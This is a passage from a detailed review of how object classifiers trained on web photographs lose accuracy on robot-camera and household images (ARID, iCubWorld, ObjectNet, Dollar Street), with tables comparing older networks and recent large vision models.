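To find out which kinds of images lowered accuracy, Loghmani and colleagues tested the web-trained ResNet-50 separately on ARID's small, occluded and cluttered images. They counted the half of the crops with the smallest area as small, and picked the occluded and cluttered images by hand. They then tried *data augmentation*, which means training on altered images. They resized the web photographs to different scales, pasted rectangles of random noise over them to imitate occlusion, and repeated the test with a network trained on the altered photographs.

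| Part of ARID | Top-1 | Top-5 | Top-1, augmented | Top-5, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 23.0% | 51.1% | 24.0% | 51.3% |
| Occluded | 27.3% | 50.8% | 31.8% | 57.7% |
| Cluttered | 55.8% | 77.7% | 54.3% | 80.2% |
| All images | 38.8% | not given | 44.1% | 70.2% |

Loghmani and colleagues conclude that small size and occlusion lower accuracy the most and that clutter is secondary. The scores fit that conclusion but don't establish it, because the team made the three parts mutually exclusive. The cluttered part therefore contains no small or occluded crops, and it tests a classifier only on objects that have neighbours but are fairly large and in plain view. On a crowded kitchen shelf, the neighbours usually hide part of the object too.

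The cluttered objects are better compared with the larger half of the crops. The smaller half averages 23.0% and all crops average 38.8%, so the larger half must average about 54.6%. The cluttered objects average 55.8%, which is about the same. So neighbouring objects alone did not visibly reduce accuracy, at least when a person had already drawn a box around the right object.

The occluded objects also come from the larger half, but accuracy on them is 27.3%, half the average for that group. This is good evidence that occlusion lowers accuracy, though people chose the images and may have preferred the more obvious cases.

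The result for small crops is harder to interpret because a crop can be small when the object is far away or when the object itself is small. ARID's lowest-scoring categories were small or elongated objects, and Loghmani and colleagues give dry batteries and glue sticks as examples of objects that are difficult for this reason. Such objects may also be hard to recognise up close, since they have few distinctive features. The gap of about 32 points between the two halves mixes the effect of having few pixels with the effect of the type of object. Separating these effects would require comparing images of the same object at different distances.

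*OpenLORIS-Object* (2019), which introduced a later set of robot images with graded levels of difficulty, criticises ARID for including variation in light, size, occlusion and clutter only "in an implicit manner". ARID's images do vary in these ways, but nobody recorded the level of each factor in a given image.

Augmentation raised the overall score by 5.3 points, from 38.8% to 44.1%. That is about a third of the gain from fine-tuning on robot images, and it required no robot images. But most of the gain came outside the categories where one would expect it. Accuracy rose by 1.0 point on small crops and 4.5 points on occluded objects, and it fell by 1.5 points on cluttered ones. For the overall rise to be 5.3 points, the larger half of the crops must have gained about 9.6 points on average, and large, unobstructed, uncluttered objects must have gained even more.

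Loghmani and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps ARID's boxes fit tightly around the objects while web photographs leave a margin, so training at several scales helped with objects that fill the whole crop. The technique did little for small crops.

In his thesis, *Object Classification for Robot Vision through RGB-D Recognition and Domain Adaptation*, Loghmani (2020) drew on ARID to recommend combining colour pictures with depth measurements and adapting networks to the kind of images the robot records.

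### Objects shown to the iCub robot

Pasquale and colleagues collected images with iCub, a humanoid robot. A person stood in front of the robot, held up an object and said its name, while software tracked the object and saved the images. The resulting dataset, iCubWorld Transformations, contains images of 200 objects, ten in each of 20 household categories.

iCub stayed in one place rather than roaming a home, and a person was trying to show it the object. Nobody framed the individual pictures, but a mug, for example, wasn't three metres away or behind a pile of dishes, so one would expect these images to be easier to classify than ARID's.

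The person moved each object in five ways. They turned it like a steering wheel with the same side facing the camera, rotated it to reveal other sides, moved it closer and further away, carried it past different backgrounds, and finally moved it about freely. The free movement lasted 40 seconds and the others lasted 20 seconds each. The team recorded every object on two days, at eight images per second.

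Eleven of the 20 categories also occur in ImageNet's competition set, so Pasquale and colleagues tested four networks trained on ImageNet (CaffeNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50) on those categories in both web photographs and robot images, without further training. They ignored the networks' scores for the other 989 categories, which left eleven possible answers for each image and made chance accuracy 9%.

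Accuracy was "~50–60%" lower on the robot's images than on ImageNet's. Pasquale and colleagues don't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative fall, although elsewhere they use "drop" for a simple difference between accuracies. The two readings give similar results when the ImageNet score is high. If a network scored 95% on ImageNet (an assumed figure), a fall of 50 to 60 points would leave it at 35–45%, and a relative fall of 50% to 60% at 38–48%.

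The score on web photographs may be inflated. Pasquale and colleagues tested on about 1,300 ImageNet photographs per category. The ImageNet competition set has only about 1,400 photographs per category, most of them for training, so the networks had probably been trained on many of the photographs used to test them. If so, part of the drop would also have appeared on web photographs the networks had not seen.

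Limiting the networks to eleven names makes the task easier. When they could answer with any of the 1,000 categories, accuracy on the robot's images fell below the 9% expected from random guessing among eleven names. Accuracy on ImageNet's photographs also fell. A household robot needs more than eleven names, though it doesn't need one for every breed of dog.

Pasquale and colleagues also checked GoogLeNet's answers frame by frame for two of the categories, mugs and soap dispensers. When the person moved the object away from the camera, most errors came when it was far off. When the person turned the object like a steering wheel, errors came at regular intervals, whenever it was far from upright, while the mugs and soap dispensers in ImageNet mostly stand on tables.

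The comparison over distance avoids the main problem with ARID's small crops. The object, the hands holding it and the side facing the camera stay the same throughout the sequence, and a few seconds later the network gets the object wrong. But the team looked at only two categories and describes the pattern only qualitatively, without reporting accuracy at each distance.

### Why retraining helped more on iCub's images

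Pasquale and colleagues then trained a new classifier on the robot's images. They left the networks unchanged and used their internal outputs as a description of each picture, so they only had to retrain the last step, from description to category name. They trained on nine objects per category, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every object had been the test object once.

Retraining raised accuracy to about 70–90%, depending on the network. Accuracy was still higher on ImageNet, but the gap was smaller for the newer networks. By a rough calculation, retraining recovered at least half of the drop, compared with about a quarter on ARID.

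Several differences between the two experiments could explain this. Pasquale and colleagues trained on nine objects per category, while Loghmani and colleagues had two. In the iCub experiment, the objects were also held up in clear view, and the classifier had 11 categories to choose from rather than the 51 in Loghmani's.

The number of objects a classifier must tell apart has a large effect on its accuracy, even when it was trained on those same objects. In *Real-world Object Recognition with Off-the-shelf Deep Conv Nets*, Pasquale, Ciliberto and colleagues (2015) showed iCub 28 objects, trained classifiers on hundreds of random subsets of them, and tested each classifier on new images of the same objects. With 15 objects, accuracy was at least 75% for 95% of the subsets. With more than four objects, accuracy reached 90% for fewer than 80% of the subsets.

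The results on ARID and iCubWorld Transformations are therefore compatible, but we can't combine them into one estimate of how much accuracy retraining would recover in a home. In both, networks trained on web photographs lose more than half their accuracy on the robot's images, and training on robot images recovers a substantial part of that loss.

### More frames or more objects

A robot can easily record thousands of images of the objects around it. Pasquale and colleagues tested whether recording more images of each object could make up for a shortage of objects. They used 15 categories from iCubWorld Transformations, with seven objects per category for training, two for tuning and one for testing, and increased the number of training images per category from 350 to 10,500.

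Training on thirty times as many images made little or no difference to the accuracy of most of the networks, although the team had expected an improvement. When they repeated the experiment with three training objects per category instead of seven, accuracy was lower and again stayed flat as they added images.

Next they kept the number of images fixed at 900 per category and varied how many objects these came from. With one object, all 900 mug images showed the same mug, and with seven, there were about 130 images of each mug. Accuracy rose by more than 20% (probably meaning percentage points) from one object to seven and was still rising at seven. The trend was the same with ten categories and with five.

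They found the same pattern in the Washington turntable set, where adding objects helped a lot but adding images of the same objects did little. With all the training objects, the classifiers reached their best accuracy using about a sixth of the images that other researchers normally train on. Accuracy levelled off at five objects per category, but only because few categories in the set have more.

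ARID's robot-trained score is therefore a weak basis for splitting the accuracy drop into parts. ARID has only two training objects per category, which is at the low end of the range where Pasquale and colleagues found large gains from adding objects. Its hundreds of crops of each object can't make up for having so few.

More images do help with a different task, recognising particular objects, such as one book among ten. When Pasquale and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise 50 objects, going from 10 to 300 images per object improved accuracy by 15–20%.

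Accuracy also depends on the kinds of view in the training images. In the 15-category task, Pasquale and colleagues trained classifiers on one of the five movements and tested them on the others. Classifiers did well only on movements included in their training. For instance, one trained on objects moving closer and further away did badly when objects turned. This surprised the team for simple changes such as size and background, which a network could have learned to handle from ImageNet's photographs. Training on the free movement worked well for all five. A few images of each kind of view were enough, and adding more of the same kind barely improved accuracy.

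All these experiments used training and test images from the same day. In a supplement, Pasquale and colleagues tested the classifiers on the second day's recordings, made in the same place with slightly different light and background. Accuracy fell by 5 to almost 30 points. The largest falls were among networks in which the team had fine-tuned every layer. New classifiers on top of unchanged GoogLeNet or ResNet-50 networks lost only about 5 points.

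A network fine-tuned on images from one home may learn the conditions on the day they were taken along with the objects. Adding frames didn't improve accuracy on the second day and sometimes reduced it. Adding objects improved accuracy on both days, though less on the second.

### Newer models on robot images

The networks in these experiments are about ten years old. Searches of recent preprints found no test of a current model on the same categories in both web photographs and robot images.

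Image classifiers have improved on web photographs. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from captioned web images. According to *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025), a large version of CLIP gets 77.0% of ImageNet's test photographs right zero-shot, meaning without training on ImageNet's categories, and newer models of the same type get 83–85%. On a cleaned version of the test set, the newer models reach 91–93%.

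Inferring accuracy on robot images from these scores would be risky. In Loghmani and colleagues' experiment, two networks that were practically tied on web photographs differed by more than ten points on the robot's images. Newer models could have closed much of the gap between web and robot accuracy, but web scores wouldn't show whether they had.

*World Robot Challenge 2020* (2022) provides some direct evidence of progress. It describes a robot built for a room-tidying competition, which used CLIP to classify objects. CLIP was more accurate than an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18, and rewording the category descriptions and removing the background from the crops each improved it further. The paper attributes CLIP's higher accuracy to its large and varied training data. But ResNet-18 was a fairly weak baseline, because the team did not retrain it and classified each picture by its nearest neighbours.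 They also did not test either model on matching web photographs.

Researchers have kept using the older robot image sets, mostly for other purposes. *On the Challenges of Open World Recognition under Shifting Visual Domains* (2021) used ARID only for testing, as the "most challenging and realistic scenario", and trained on turntable and computer-generated images. *Contrastive Learning for Cross-Domain Open World Recognition* (2022) treated 25 of the 51 categories as unknown, to measure whether a network can learn new categories over time and reject objects outside the categories it has learned. *Continual Learning for Autonomous Robots* (2024) tested on OpenLORIS-Object with EfficientNet-B0, another network trained in the older way. *TiROD* (2024) introduced images from a very small mobile robot to study how detectors adapt to new surroundings.

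*EgoObjects* (2023) contains more than 14,000 objects in at least 368 categories, a variety that the robot sets lack. But people recorded it with camera glasses or with phones held close to their eyes. The cameras therefore moved with a person's head or hand, at a person's height, and usually towards whatever interested them.

The most recent robotics papers mostly use *vision-language models*, which take pictures and text as input and output text. Their tasks differ so much from naming one of 51 categories that their scores can look misleadingly good next to ARID's. In *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), for example, a model from the Qwen family detects objects in scenes where a robot arm is sorting rubbish or setting a table. It missed objects in 5.3% of cases, mixed up their names in 1.8% and placed the box around an object badly in 0.6%. Repeating the request whenever the number of objects was wrong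 brought the success rate to 94.4%. But the prompt lists the objects and how many there are, sometimes only two, so the model only has to match a short list of names to things in the picture. The cameras also cover only a small work area.

Objects are harder to find when requests are longer or vaguer. *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory* (2026) describes a system that searches a robot's stored images for an object the user asks for. SAM 3, a model that finds and outlines objects described in text, found 92% of the objects it should have (its recall) when given short, generic names. Recall dropped sharply for more complex descriptions, but less in versions of the system that used a language model to interpret the request. The paper doesn't compare these results with the same searches on web photographs, so they don't show how much the robot's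 camera and position reduce recall.

Changing the objects themselves can still worsen the captions that vision-language models write. In *Fake or Real, Can Robots Tell?* (2025), a robot arm photographed objects from directly above, and several models captioned each crop. The captions were worse for 3D-printed copies than for the real objects, and larger models weren't consistently more robust. Since the same camera took both sets of pictures, the cause must be the copies' unusual materials and textures. Although 3D-printed copies are rare in homes, people own plenty of toys and ornaments shaped like other things.

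*J-ORA* (2025) tested GPT-4o and several open models on pictures from a robot's viewpoint and found that adding descriptions of objects' attributes improved recognition. It also lacks a matching set of web photographs.

*A Scene Language Model for Open-Vocabulary Scene Mapping* (2026) is the closest recent parallel to ARID. It describes a system that maps the objects a robot passes. In a laboratory, the system found 35 of the 44 objects on the team's inventory, or 80%. Most of those it missed were small or thin, and hard to recognise at the resolution available. In an office, it seldom missed objects but often described them vaguely or counted them twice. It listed a leather armchair as a "dark chair" and a server rack as several separate computers. Forty-four objects in one laboratory are too few for a precise estimate, but the objects it missed there are similar to the batteries and glue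 sticks that ResNet-50 got wrong in 2017.

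## Household photographs taken by people: ObjectNet and Dollar Street

ARID and the iCub images each show 200 objects or fewer, in a single place. Photographs that people take at home can cover far more objects and rooms, though a person again holds the camera. The best-known collection of this kind is *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019), a test set of 50,000 photographs in 313 categories. ImageNet shares 113 of these categories, so researchers can test the same network on both.

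### Photographs taken to order

Barbu and colleagues hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk to take pictures, whereas ImageNet's makers had hired workers there to judge them. For each picture, software randomly chose a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), a camera angle (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 orientations for the object. Chairs in web photographs nearly always stand upright on a floor, and a classifier can come to depend on that, but a chair in ObjectNet may be lying on its back in a washroom.

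An app on the worker's phone listed ten kinds of object, and the worker chose one that was in the house or asked for ten more. The app described the object in a few words but, except for a rough sketch of forks and spoons, showed no example, because an example would have led workers to pick objects that looked like it. An animated block with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, then turned from the usual pose to the assigned one. The app laid the block over the camera's picture so that the worker could line up the real object with it. Workers got within about 20 degrees of the assigned orientation. They spent about a minute and a half on each picture and were paid roughly $10 an hour.

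The categories came from a list of 420 common household objects. Barbu and colleagues removed 55, for instance because people can't easily move them (beds) or shouldn't (fire alarms), and another 52 because too few workers owned one. The app offered rarely photographed objects more often, so each category ended up with about 160 pictures.

Almost 6,000 workers sent in 95,824 pictures, and the team threw out nearly half. In 23% of them, the worker had photographed a screen instead of an object. Another 20% came from places where many workers used the same rooms. But checkers were told to reject a picture only if it clearly broke the rules. ImageNet's voting rule, by contrast, removed pictures that strangers couldn't recognise.

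ObjectNet is much stronger statistically than a robot's recordings. Workers sent in an average of 16 pictures each, so its images come from a great many homes, whereas ARID has hundreds of crops of each object.

ObjectNet has no training set, and its licence forbids training on the pictures. Each picture has a red border one pixel wide, which testers must remove. The border helps people find stray copies in training collections.

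### The fall in 2019

Barbu and colleagues tested six networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018), on the 113 shared categories. Top-1 and top-5 accuracy were both 40–45% lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet's photographs of those categories. Newer networks scored higher on both sets, but the gap did not shrink.

The reported fall of 40–45% must be in percentage points, though this isn't specified. ResNet-152, a deeper version of the ResNet-50 in the ARID experiment, scored 29% top-1 on ObjectNet. A fall of 40 to 45 points puts its ImageNet score on the shared categories at 69–74%. A relative fall of 40–45% would put that score at 48–53%. That is far too low, because ResNet-152 classifies more than three quarters of all ImageNet test photographs correctly and the shared categories are only slightly harder than average. ResNet-152 therefore lost about 60% of its accuracy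 on these categories, close to the proportion ResNet-50 lost on ARID.

That is surprising, because ObjectNet is easier than ARID in some ways. Barbu and colleagues deliberately kept its objects mostly centred and rarely hidden. In a preliminary test, seven people asked which objects were in the pictures were right about 95% of the time.

The team then made one exception to their rule against training on the pictures, and retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of them. With 8 pictures per category, top-1 accuracy on the shared categories rose from 29% to 39%. It reached 45% with 16 pictures per category and 50% with 64, which was half the dataset. Training on pictures like those in the test therefore recovered about half of the lost accuracy, compared with about a quarter on ARID. Part of the gain may come from a shorter list of possible answers, if the retrained layer covered only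 the 113 shared categories. On all 313 categories, training with 64 pictures per category gave only 31% accuracy.

Barbu and colleagues take these modest gains as a sign that the difficulty comes from the assigned poses and rooms rather than from some quirk of the pictures. They note that training on 8 pictures per category had raised accuracy by about 37% on eleven other datasets. But that gain seems to have been measured from a classifier trained on a single picture per category, which leaves more room to improve. Also, retraining only the last layer can't help if the earlier layers have already lost the details that distinguish a plate seen edge-on.

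### Rotation, background and viewpoint

Every ObjectNet picture comes with its assigned room, camera angle and orientation, so the dataset seems well suited to finding out which of them lowers accuracy. Barbu and colleagues report that ResNet-152's accuracy varied by 15% across backgrounds, 20% across rotations and 15% across viewpoints. They conclude that these three factors account for much of the fall in accuracy.

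The figures don't support that conclusion well. The team ranked the conditions from highest to lowest accuracy within each category before averaging over categories. The "best background" may be the kitchen for mugs and the bedroom for pillows, so the 15% is not a difference between kitchens and bedrooms, and a robot builder can't use it to decide which rooms or angles to worry about.

Ranking also produces a gap when the room or viewpoint has no effect. Suppose ResNet-152 had a 29% chance of getting each picture in a category right, whichever of the four rooms it was taken in. With 160 pictures per category, or about 40 per room, the best room would still beat the worst by about 15 points on average. For three viewpoints with about 53 pictures each, the gap would be about 10 points. Both gaps would be a few points smaller across the real mix of categories, because accuracy varies less by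 chance in categories where the network is nearly always wrong. Even so, chance could explain most of the reported gap for backgrounds and more than half of the one for viewpoints.

The same problem affects the claim that accuracy mostly returns to ImageNet's level if one keeps only the better-performing conditions. Choosing conditions by their score raises the score even if the conditions have no effect on accuracy.

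Pose may still reduce accuracy, and experiments that turn a rendered object a few degrees at a time test this far more directly than ObjectNet does. ObjectNet establishes the size of the total drop in accuracy but provides only weak evidence of how much each cause contributes.

Differences between categories were much larger. ResNet-152 got 60–80% of plungers, safety pins and drills right, but under 5% of French presses, pitchers and plates.

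### How much comes back when a person draws the box

Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, objected that the test mixes two tasks. ImageNet's photographs mostly show one object, while a picture taken in a kitchen may show several, and the classifier is not given any indication of which one the label refers to. If a worker photographs a mug next to a kettle and the network predicts "kettle", the prediction is counted as wrong.

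Borji drew boxes around the labelled objects in all 18,574 pictures of the shared categories, then ran six networks on the boxed parts alone. Three of them, AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, had also been in the original test. Their accuracy on the boxes was 10–15% higher than Barbu and colleagues had reported for the whole pictures. When Borji ran both tests with his own code, the gain was around 20–30%. His scores on whole pictures were lower than the original ones, possibly because he didn't average each network's answers over several altered copies of a picture. Accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%.

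If boxes add 10 to 15 points, between 25 and 35 points of the original 40–45 point fall remain. In Borji's best case, boxes add 30 points to the original scores, which would still leave a gap of at least 15 points. He concludes that ObjectNet is still much harder than ImageNet.

The remaining gap may be larger than that, because he did not crop the ImageNet photographs. The labelled object covers about a third of an average ImageNet picture, so cropping those pictures as tightly might have raised the ImageNet scores too.

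Boxes seem to help for two reasons. Networks trained on pictures of single objects do better on single objects, and cropping removes things that could mislead any network. Borji tested the second effect separately with ten categories from COCO, a collection of web photographs with several objects in each. He fine-tuned one copy of ResNet-18 on whole pictures, one on boxes and one on objects cut out along their outlines, then tested each on the kind of picture it was trained on. The scores were 66.9%, 78% and 80.3%. The 11-point gain from boxes is probably not chance, but the difference between boxes and outlines could be, because there were only 300 test pictures.

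Nobody draws boxes around objects for a household robot, so Borji's scores, like those on ARID's crops, assume a nearly perfect detector. If a real detector finds 80% of the objects and the classifier names 70% of the resulting crops correctly (both numbers are invented), the robot correctly names 56% of the objects. But the original test doesn't match a robot's task either, because a robot that passes crops to its classifier never has to guess which object in a whole kitchen is the intended one. Borji proposed running detectors on ObjectNet, which would come closer, and expected a significant drop there as well.

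### Labels

While drawing the boxes, Borji found mislabelled pictures, including some labelled as a pillow, a skirt and a tray. He also found ObjectNet categories that are hard to tell apart in principle, such as bath towels and dishrags, padlocks and combination locks, and T-shirts and sweaters. Some containers are recognisable only from the writing on them. He thought many pictures were hard even for people, because of dim light, an unusual example of an object, or a hand covering most of a sock.

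He gives examples of bad labels rather than a count, so their share is unknown, but it can't be large. If people agree with the labels about 95% of the time, wrong labels and unrecognisable objects together make up around 5% of the pictures. The 95% figure comes from a small preliminary test, and people who list everything they see have more chances to match the label than a network that gives one answer. Even so, wrong labels could account for only a few of the 40–45 points of lost accuracy.

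Labelling only one object in a crowded picture is probably a bigger problem than labelling an object wrongly. Top-5 accuracy only partly fixes this, because a network can correctly name five objects in the picture and still miss the labelled one. Borji would rather label every object and accept any of them as correct. It's unclear how crowded ObjectNet's pictures are, though. In *ObjectNet Dataset*, an earlier version of the reanalysis, Borji (2020) admits that he hadn't measured whether they contain more objects than ImageNet's, and Barbu and colleagues describe many of the backgrounds as not particularly cluttered.

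### Scores in 2025

By 2025, the largest models scored far higher on ObjectNet than any network in the 2019 test. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe a family of Meta models trained on 5.4 billion captioned web images and then on 22 million videos. They compared these models with SigLIP 2, a competing family. The scores below are zero-shot.

| Model | ImageNet, 1,000 categories | ObjectNet, 113 shared categories | ObjectNet, all 313 |
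|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder, small | 78.4% | 71.9% | 58.3% |
| Perception Encoder, medium | 83.5% | 84.7% | 74.3% |
| Perception Encoder, large | 85.4% | 88.2% | 79.0% |
| SigLIP 2, small | 78.2% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| SigLIP 2, medium | 83.1% | 84.4% | 73.2% |
| SigLIP 2, large | 85.0% | 88.0% | 78.1% |

An intermediate version of Perception Encoder had already scored 87.5% on ObjectNet's shared categories and 83.7% on ImageNet.

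The scores in this table don't show that ObjectNet has become easier than ImageNet, because the two tests use different sets of categories. The ImageNet test covers 1,000 categories, including many breeds of dog, while the usual ObjectNet test covers 113 everyday objects. Problems with ImageNet's labels also lower its scores, and similar models get over 90% on a cleaned version. The 2019 comparison used the same 113 categories for both datasets, so the 40–45 point fall it found can't be compared with the difference between columns in this table.

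Comparing ObjectNet scores over time is safer, although the old networks learned ImageNet's categories and the new ones match pictures to words. On the shared categories, ResNet-152 scored 29% and the large Perception Encoder scored 88.2%. The best networks in the 2019 test scored higher than ResNet-152, but the gap between their ImageNet and ObjectNet scores was about as large. Having fewer names to choose from can't explain most of the improvement. When Barbu and colleagues retrained ResNet-152 on 64 ObjectNet pictures for each of the 313 categories, it scored 31% on those categories. The large Perception Encoder scores 79.0% on the same categories, apparently without training on any of the pictures.

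Bolya and colleagues prepared each test set in two ways, by cropping each picture to its center and by squashing the whole picture into a square, and reported the higher score. This slightly inflates every model's score. The effect may be larger on ObjectNet, where the object is usually in the middle and cropping away the edges works like drawing a rough box around it.

### Small models still lose a lot

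A robot that runs its classifier on a small onboard computer may not have room for a model with two billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reports scores that suggest model size affects accuracy far more on ObjectNet than on web photographs. DINOv3 is another family of models from Meta, trained on images without captions.

| DINOv3 model | Parameters | ImageNet with revised labels | ObjectNet |
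|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 21 million | 87.0% | 50.9% |
| ViT-S+ | 29 million | 88.0% | 54.6% |
| ViT-B | 86 million | 89.3% | 64.1% |
| ViT-L | 300 million | 90.2% | 74.8% |
| ViT-H+ | 840 million | 90.3% | 78.6% |

From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy rises by 3.3 points on web photographs and by 27.7 points on ObjectNet. Someone comparing only ImageNet scores would see little reason to choose the larger model. The two ResNets in the ARID experiment followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. The smallest DINOv3 model, which its makers intend for devices such as laptops, still scores 36 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, close to the drop found in 2019.

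These ObjectNet scores aren't comparable with the zero-shot ones. The medium Perception Encoder scores 74.9% in the test by Siméoni and colleagues and 84.7% in the test by Bolya and colleagues, and the medium SigLIP 2's scores differ by about as much. This is probably because a model trained without captions needs an extra classifier, trained on ImageNet's labels, before it can name anything. If so, the DINOv3 scores come from a set-up closer to the 2019 one. In both tests, the best models score far above ResNet-152's 29%.

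### Which changes in training raised the score

Bolya and colleagues also measured how much of the rise comes from the way a model is trained, rather than from more data, the obvious explanation. They started with a standard version of CLIP and made one change at a time, keeping the data at 2.3 billion captioned images and the amount of computing roughly fixed. Each row includes all the changes above it.

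| Change | ImageNet | ObjectNet, shared categories |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP training | 78.9% | 73.7% |
| Start with small images, then enlarge them | 78.9% | 72.4% |
| Compare more images with captions at once | 79.5% | 74.1% |
| Different optimiser, larger training steps | 79.9% | 74.3% |
| Finish at 336 pixels instead of 224 | 80.4% | 75.6% |
| Better encoding of position in the image | 80.7% | 77.4% |
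| Learned weighting of the parts of the image | 81.0% | 78.4% |
| Random crops, brightness changes, mirroring | 81.1% | 80.8% |
| Consistent output when parts are hidden | 81.3% | 80.9% |

In total, accuracy rose by 7.2 points on ObjectNet and 2.4 on ImageNet. The largest single gain on ObjectNet, 2.4 points, came from randomly altering the training images. Random crops cut objects off or push them towards the edge, and changes in brightness imitate poor light. The same step added only 0.1 points on ImageNet, so anyone tuning this model on ImageNet alone might have dropped it.

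Hiding parts of the training images, which might prepare a classifier for partly hidden objects, added just 0.1 points on ObjectNet. Objects in ObjectNet are rarely hidden, so this result is weak evidence about how much the method would help a robot.

The individual gains are approximate because they depend on the order of the changes. Standard training on 2.3 billion images, in the first row, already gave 73.7%, and the changes together added 7 points. So most of the improvement since 2019 must come from the larger and more varied data, the captions, the newer type of network, or some mix of these, which the experiment doesn't separate.

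Training on 22 million videos also raised the large model's accuracy from 87.1% to 88.2% on ObjectNet, and from 85.2% to 85.4% on ImageNet. In a separate experiment on the intermediate version, Bolya and colleagues used 17 million videos and compared several kinds of caption. Using only the videos' own titles and descriptions raised accuracy on ObjectNet from 85.8% to 87.1%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell by 0.1 points. Detailed captions written by other models brought ObjectNet accuracy to 87.5%. Most of the gain on ObjectNet therefore didn't depend on better captions, and may come from the video frames. People choose what to film, but they don't compose each frame, and an object in a video turns, moves off-centre and changes size.

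### What a score of 88% covers

One possible explanation for these scores is that web collections are now large enough to include the views ImageNet lacked. Few people photograph a chair from above, but a view that occurs once in a million pictures would occur about once in ImageNet's 1.4 million competition images and 5,400 times in 5.4 billion. The zero-shot scores on all 313 categories fit this explanation well, and so does the size of the gain, which is hard to attribute to better scoring or shorter lists.

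The gain could also come from copies of ObjectNet's own pictures in the training data, since the pictures have been online since 2019. Their red border would make the copies fairly easy to find, unless someone had cropped it off. But a model would gain little from the copies unless they had the right captions.

The other reading is that ObjectNet leaves out most of what makes a robot's images hard to classify. The people who took its photographs stood near the object, centred it, and checked that the picture wasn't too blurry. The objects are neither very small nor very large. On ARID, accuracy was lowest for small and partly hidden objects, which ObjectNet mostly avoids. In a typical robot camera, a mug three metres away is 15 pixels wide, and training the classifier on five billion images instead of a million doesn't change that.

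ObjectNet also includes views that a robot seldom sees in a home, which makes homes easier than ObjectNet in that respect. Workers turned objects to orientations from the full range of possible rotations, while most mugs in a real kitchen stand upright or lie in the dishwasher.

Both readings are probably right. Large models have become much better at recognising objects in unusual poses and rooms, which used to greatly reduce their accuracy. This should help a robot once it is close to an object and has it in clear view. But the ObjectNet score barely reflects how well a model handles distance, blur or occlusion. The recent mapping system in the previous section still missed some objects, mostly small and thin ones, which suggests that those problems remain.

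### Differences between homes

An average over many homes can hide large differences between them. ObjectNet can't show these differences well because its workers all had a smartphone and a Mechanical Turk account, so its poorest households are probably not very poor.

Dollar Street covers a much wider range. Anna Rosling Rönnlund of Gapminder, a Swedish foundation, started it as a website where people can see how others live at different incomes. According to *Predicting Economic Welfare with Images on Wealth* (2022), the photographers interview each household to work out what it consumes in a month. The project uses consumption rather than income because savings and loans keep it steadier. In the version that *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) used, households range from $27 to $19,671 a month, adjusted for local prices.

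DeVries and colleagues (2019), in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, ran six object-recognition systems on Dollar Street's pictures of household items. All six were more accurate on pictures from richer homes. Accuracy was about 10% lower for households on less than $50 a month than for those on more than $3,500. The paper doesn't specify whether this means percentage points, but either way the difference is much smaller than the 40–45 points between ImageNet and ObjectNet. It adds to whatever accuracy a classifier loses in homes generally.

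They also mapped average accuracy by country, but the map needs caution because the number of homes is small. *Digital Divides in Scene Recognition* (2024) gives 264 homes in 54 countries, and *Predicting Economic Welfare with Images on Wealth* gives 430 families in 66. Either way, the average is between five and seven homes per country. If the homes in one country happen to be poorer, its colour on the map reflects income as much as geography. The comparison by income is more reliable because it pools homes from many countries.

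The gap has at least two possible explanations, which call for different remedies. One is that the objects themselves differ. *Culture Affordance Atlas* gives the example of a straw mat that Dollar Street labels "bed" because the household sleeps on it. A classifier that answers "mat" is marked wrong, even though the picture shows a mat. This is the class-posterior shift described earlier, where the same label covers different objects. The paper's remedy is to relabel each picture with both the object's ordinary name and its function, such as "object used for sleeping".

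The pictures may also differ in ways unrelated to the kind of object, for example if poorer homes are darker or more crowded. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) tries to separate these causes. Annotators compared each of about 14,000 Dollar Street pictures with three typical pictures of the same category and marked how it differed in pose, size, style, occlusion and other factors. Researchers can use these marks to check which differences are both more common in poorer homes and more often accompanied by a wrong answer. The results are still correlations, since nobody photographed the same objects in both rich and poor homes.

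Progress on other tests has only partly carried over to Dollar Street. Bolya and colleagues tested the Perception Encoder on a version that apparently has 58 categories. The small model scored 52.1% and the large one 62.3%, a gain of 10.2 points, compared with 16.3 on ObjectNet's shared categories. Going from the small to the large SigLIP 2 model added 14.4 points on ObjectNet but only 3.4 on Dollar Street (from 55.9% to 59.3%).

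The best model gets 62% on Dollar Street and 79% on all of ObjectNet, which has over five times as many categories. Some of the shortfall on Dollar Street must come from labels like the straw mat's, and there is no human score to show how high a classifier could go. Such labels would also limit how much larger models can improve, so the slow progress on Dollar Street doesn't by itself show that these models fail to recognise what is in poorer homes. Testing that would require scoring them on the relabelled pictures, separately for each income level.

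## Experiments that change one viewing condition at a time

A web photograph of a mug and a robot's image of one usually differ in angle, distance, light, background and camera, so when a classifier names the mug correctly only in the web photograph, it is unclear which difference caused the error. ARID and ObjectNet both have this problem. Experimenters can avoid it by changing one condition at a time, either in computer-rendered images of objects or in repeated photographs of the same picture. They can then tell which condition lowered the accuracy, but their images are artificial, and the effect may be larger or smaller in a home.

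### Objects in random poses

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested how well a network recognises objects from any side. They bought about 100 three-dimensional computer models and kept the 30 that rendered best. All 30 were objects found on roads, such as school buses, fire engines and traffic lights, so the test included no kitchen objects. The team rendered each object on plain grey and gave the images to Inception-v3, a network trained on ImageNet. It classified 83% of the images from ordinary angles correctly, compared with 77% of ImageNet's own photographs, so the rendering itself did little harm.

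They then placed each object at random positions and orientations. For the median object, the network got 3.09% of the images right.

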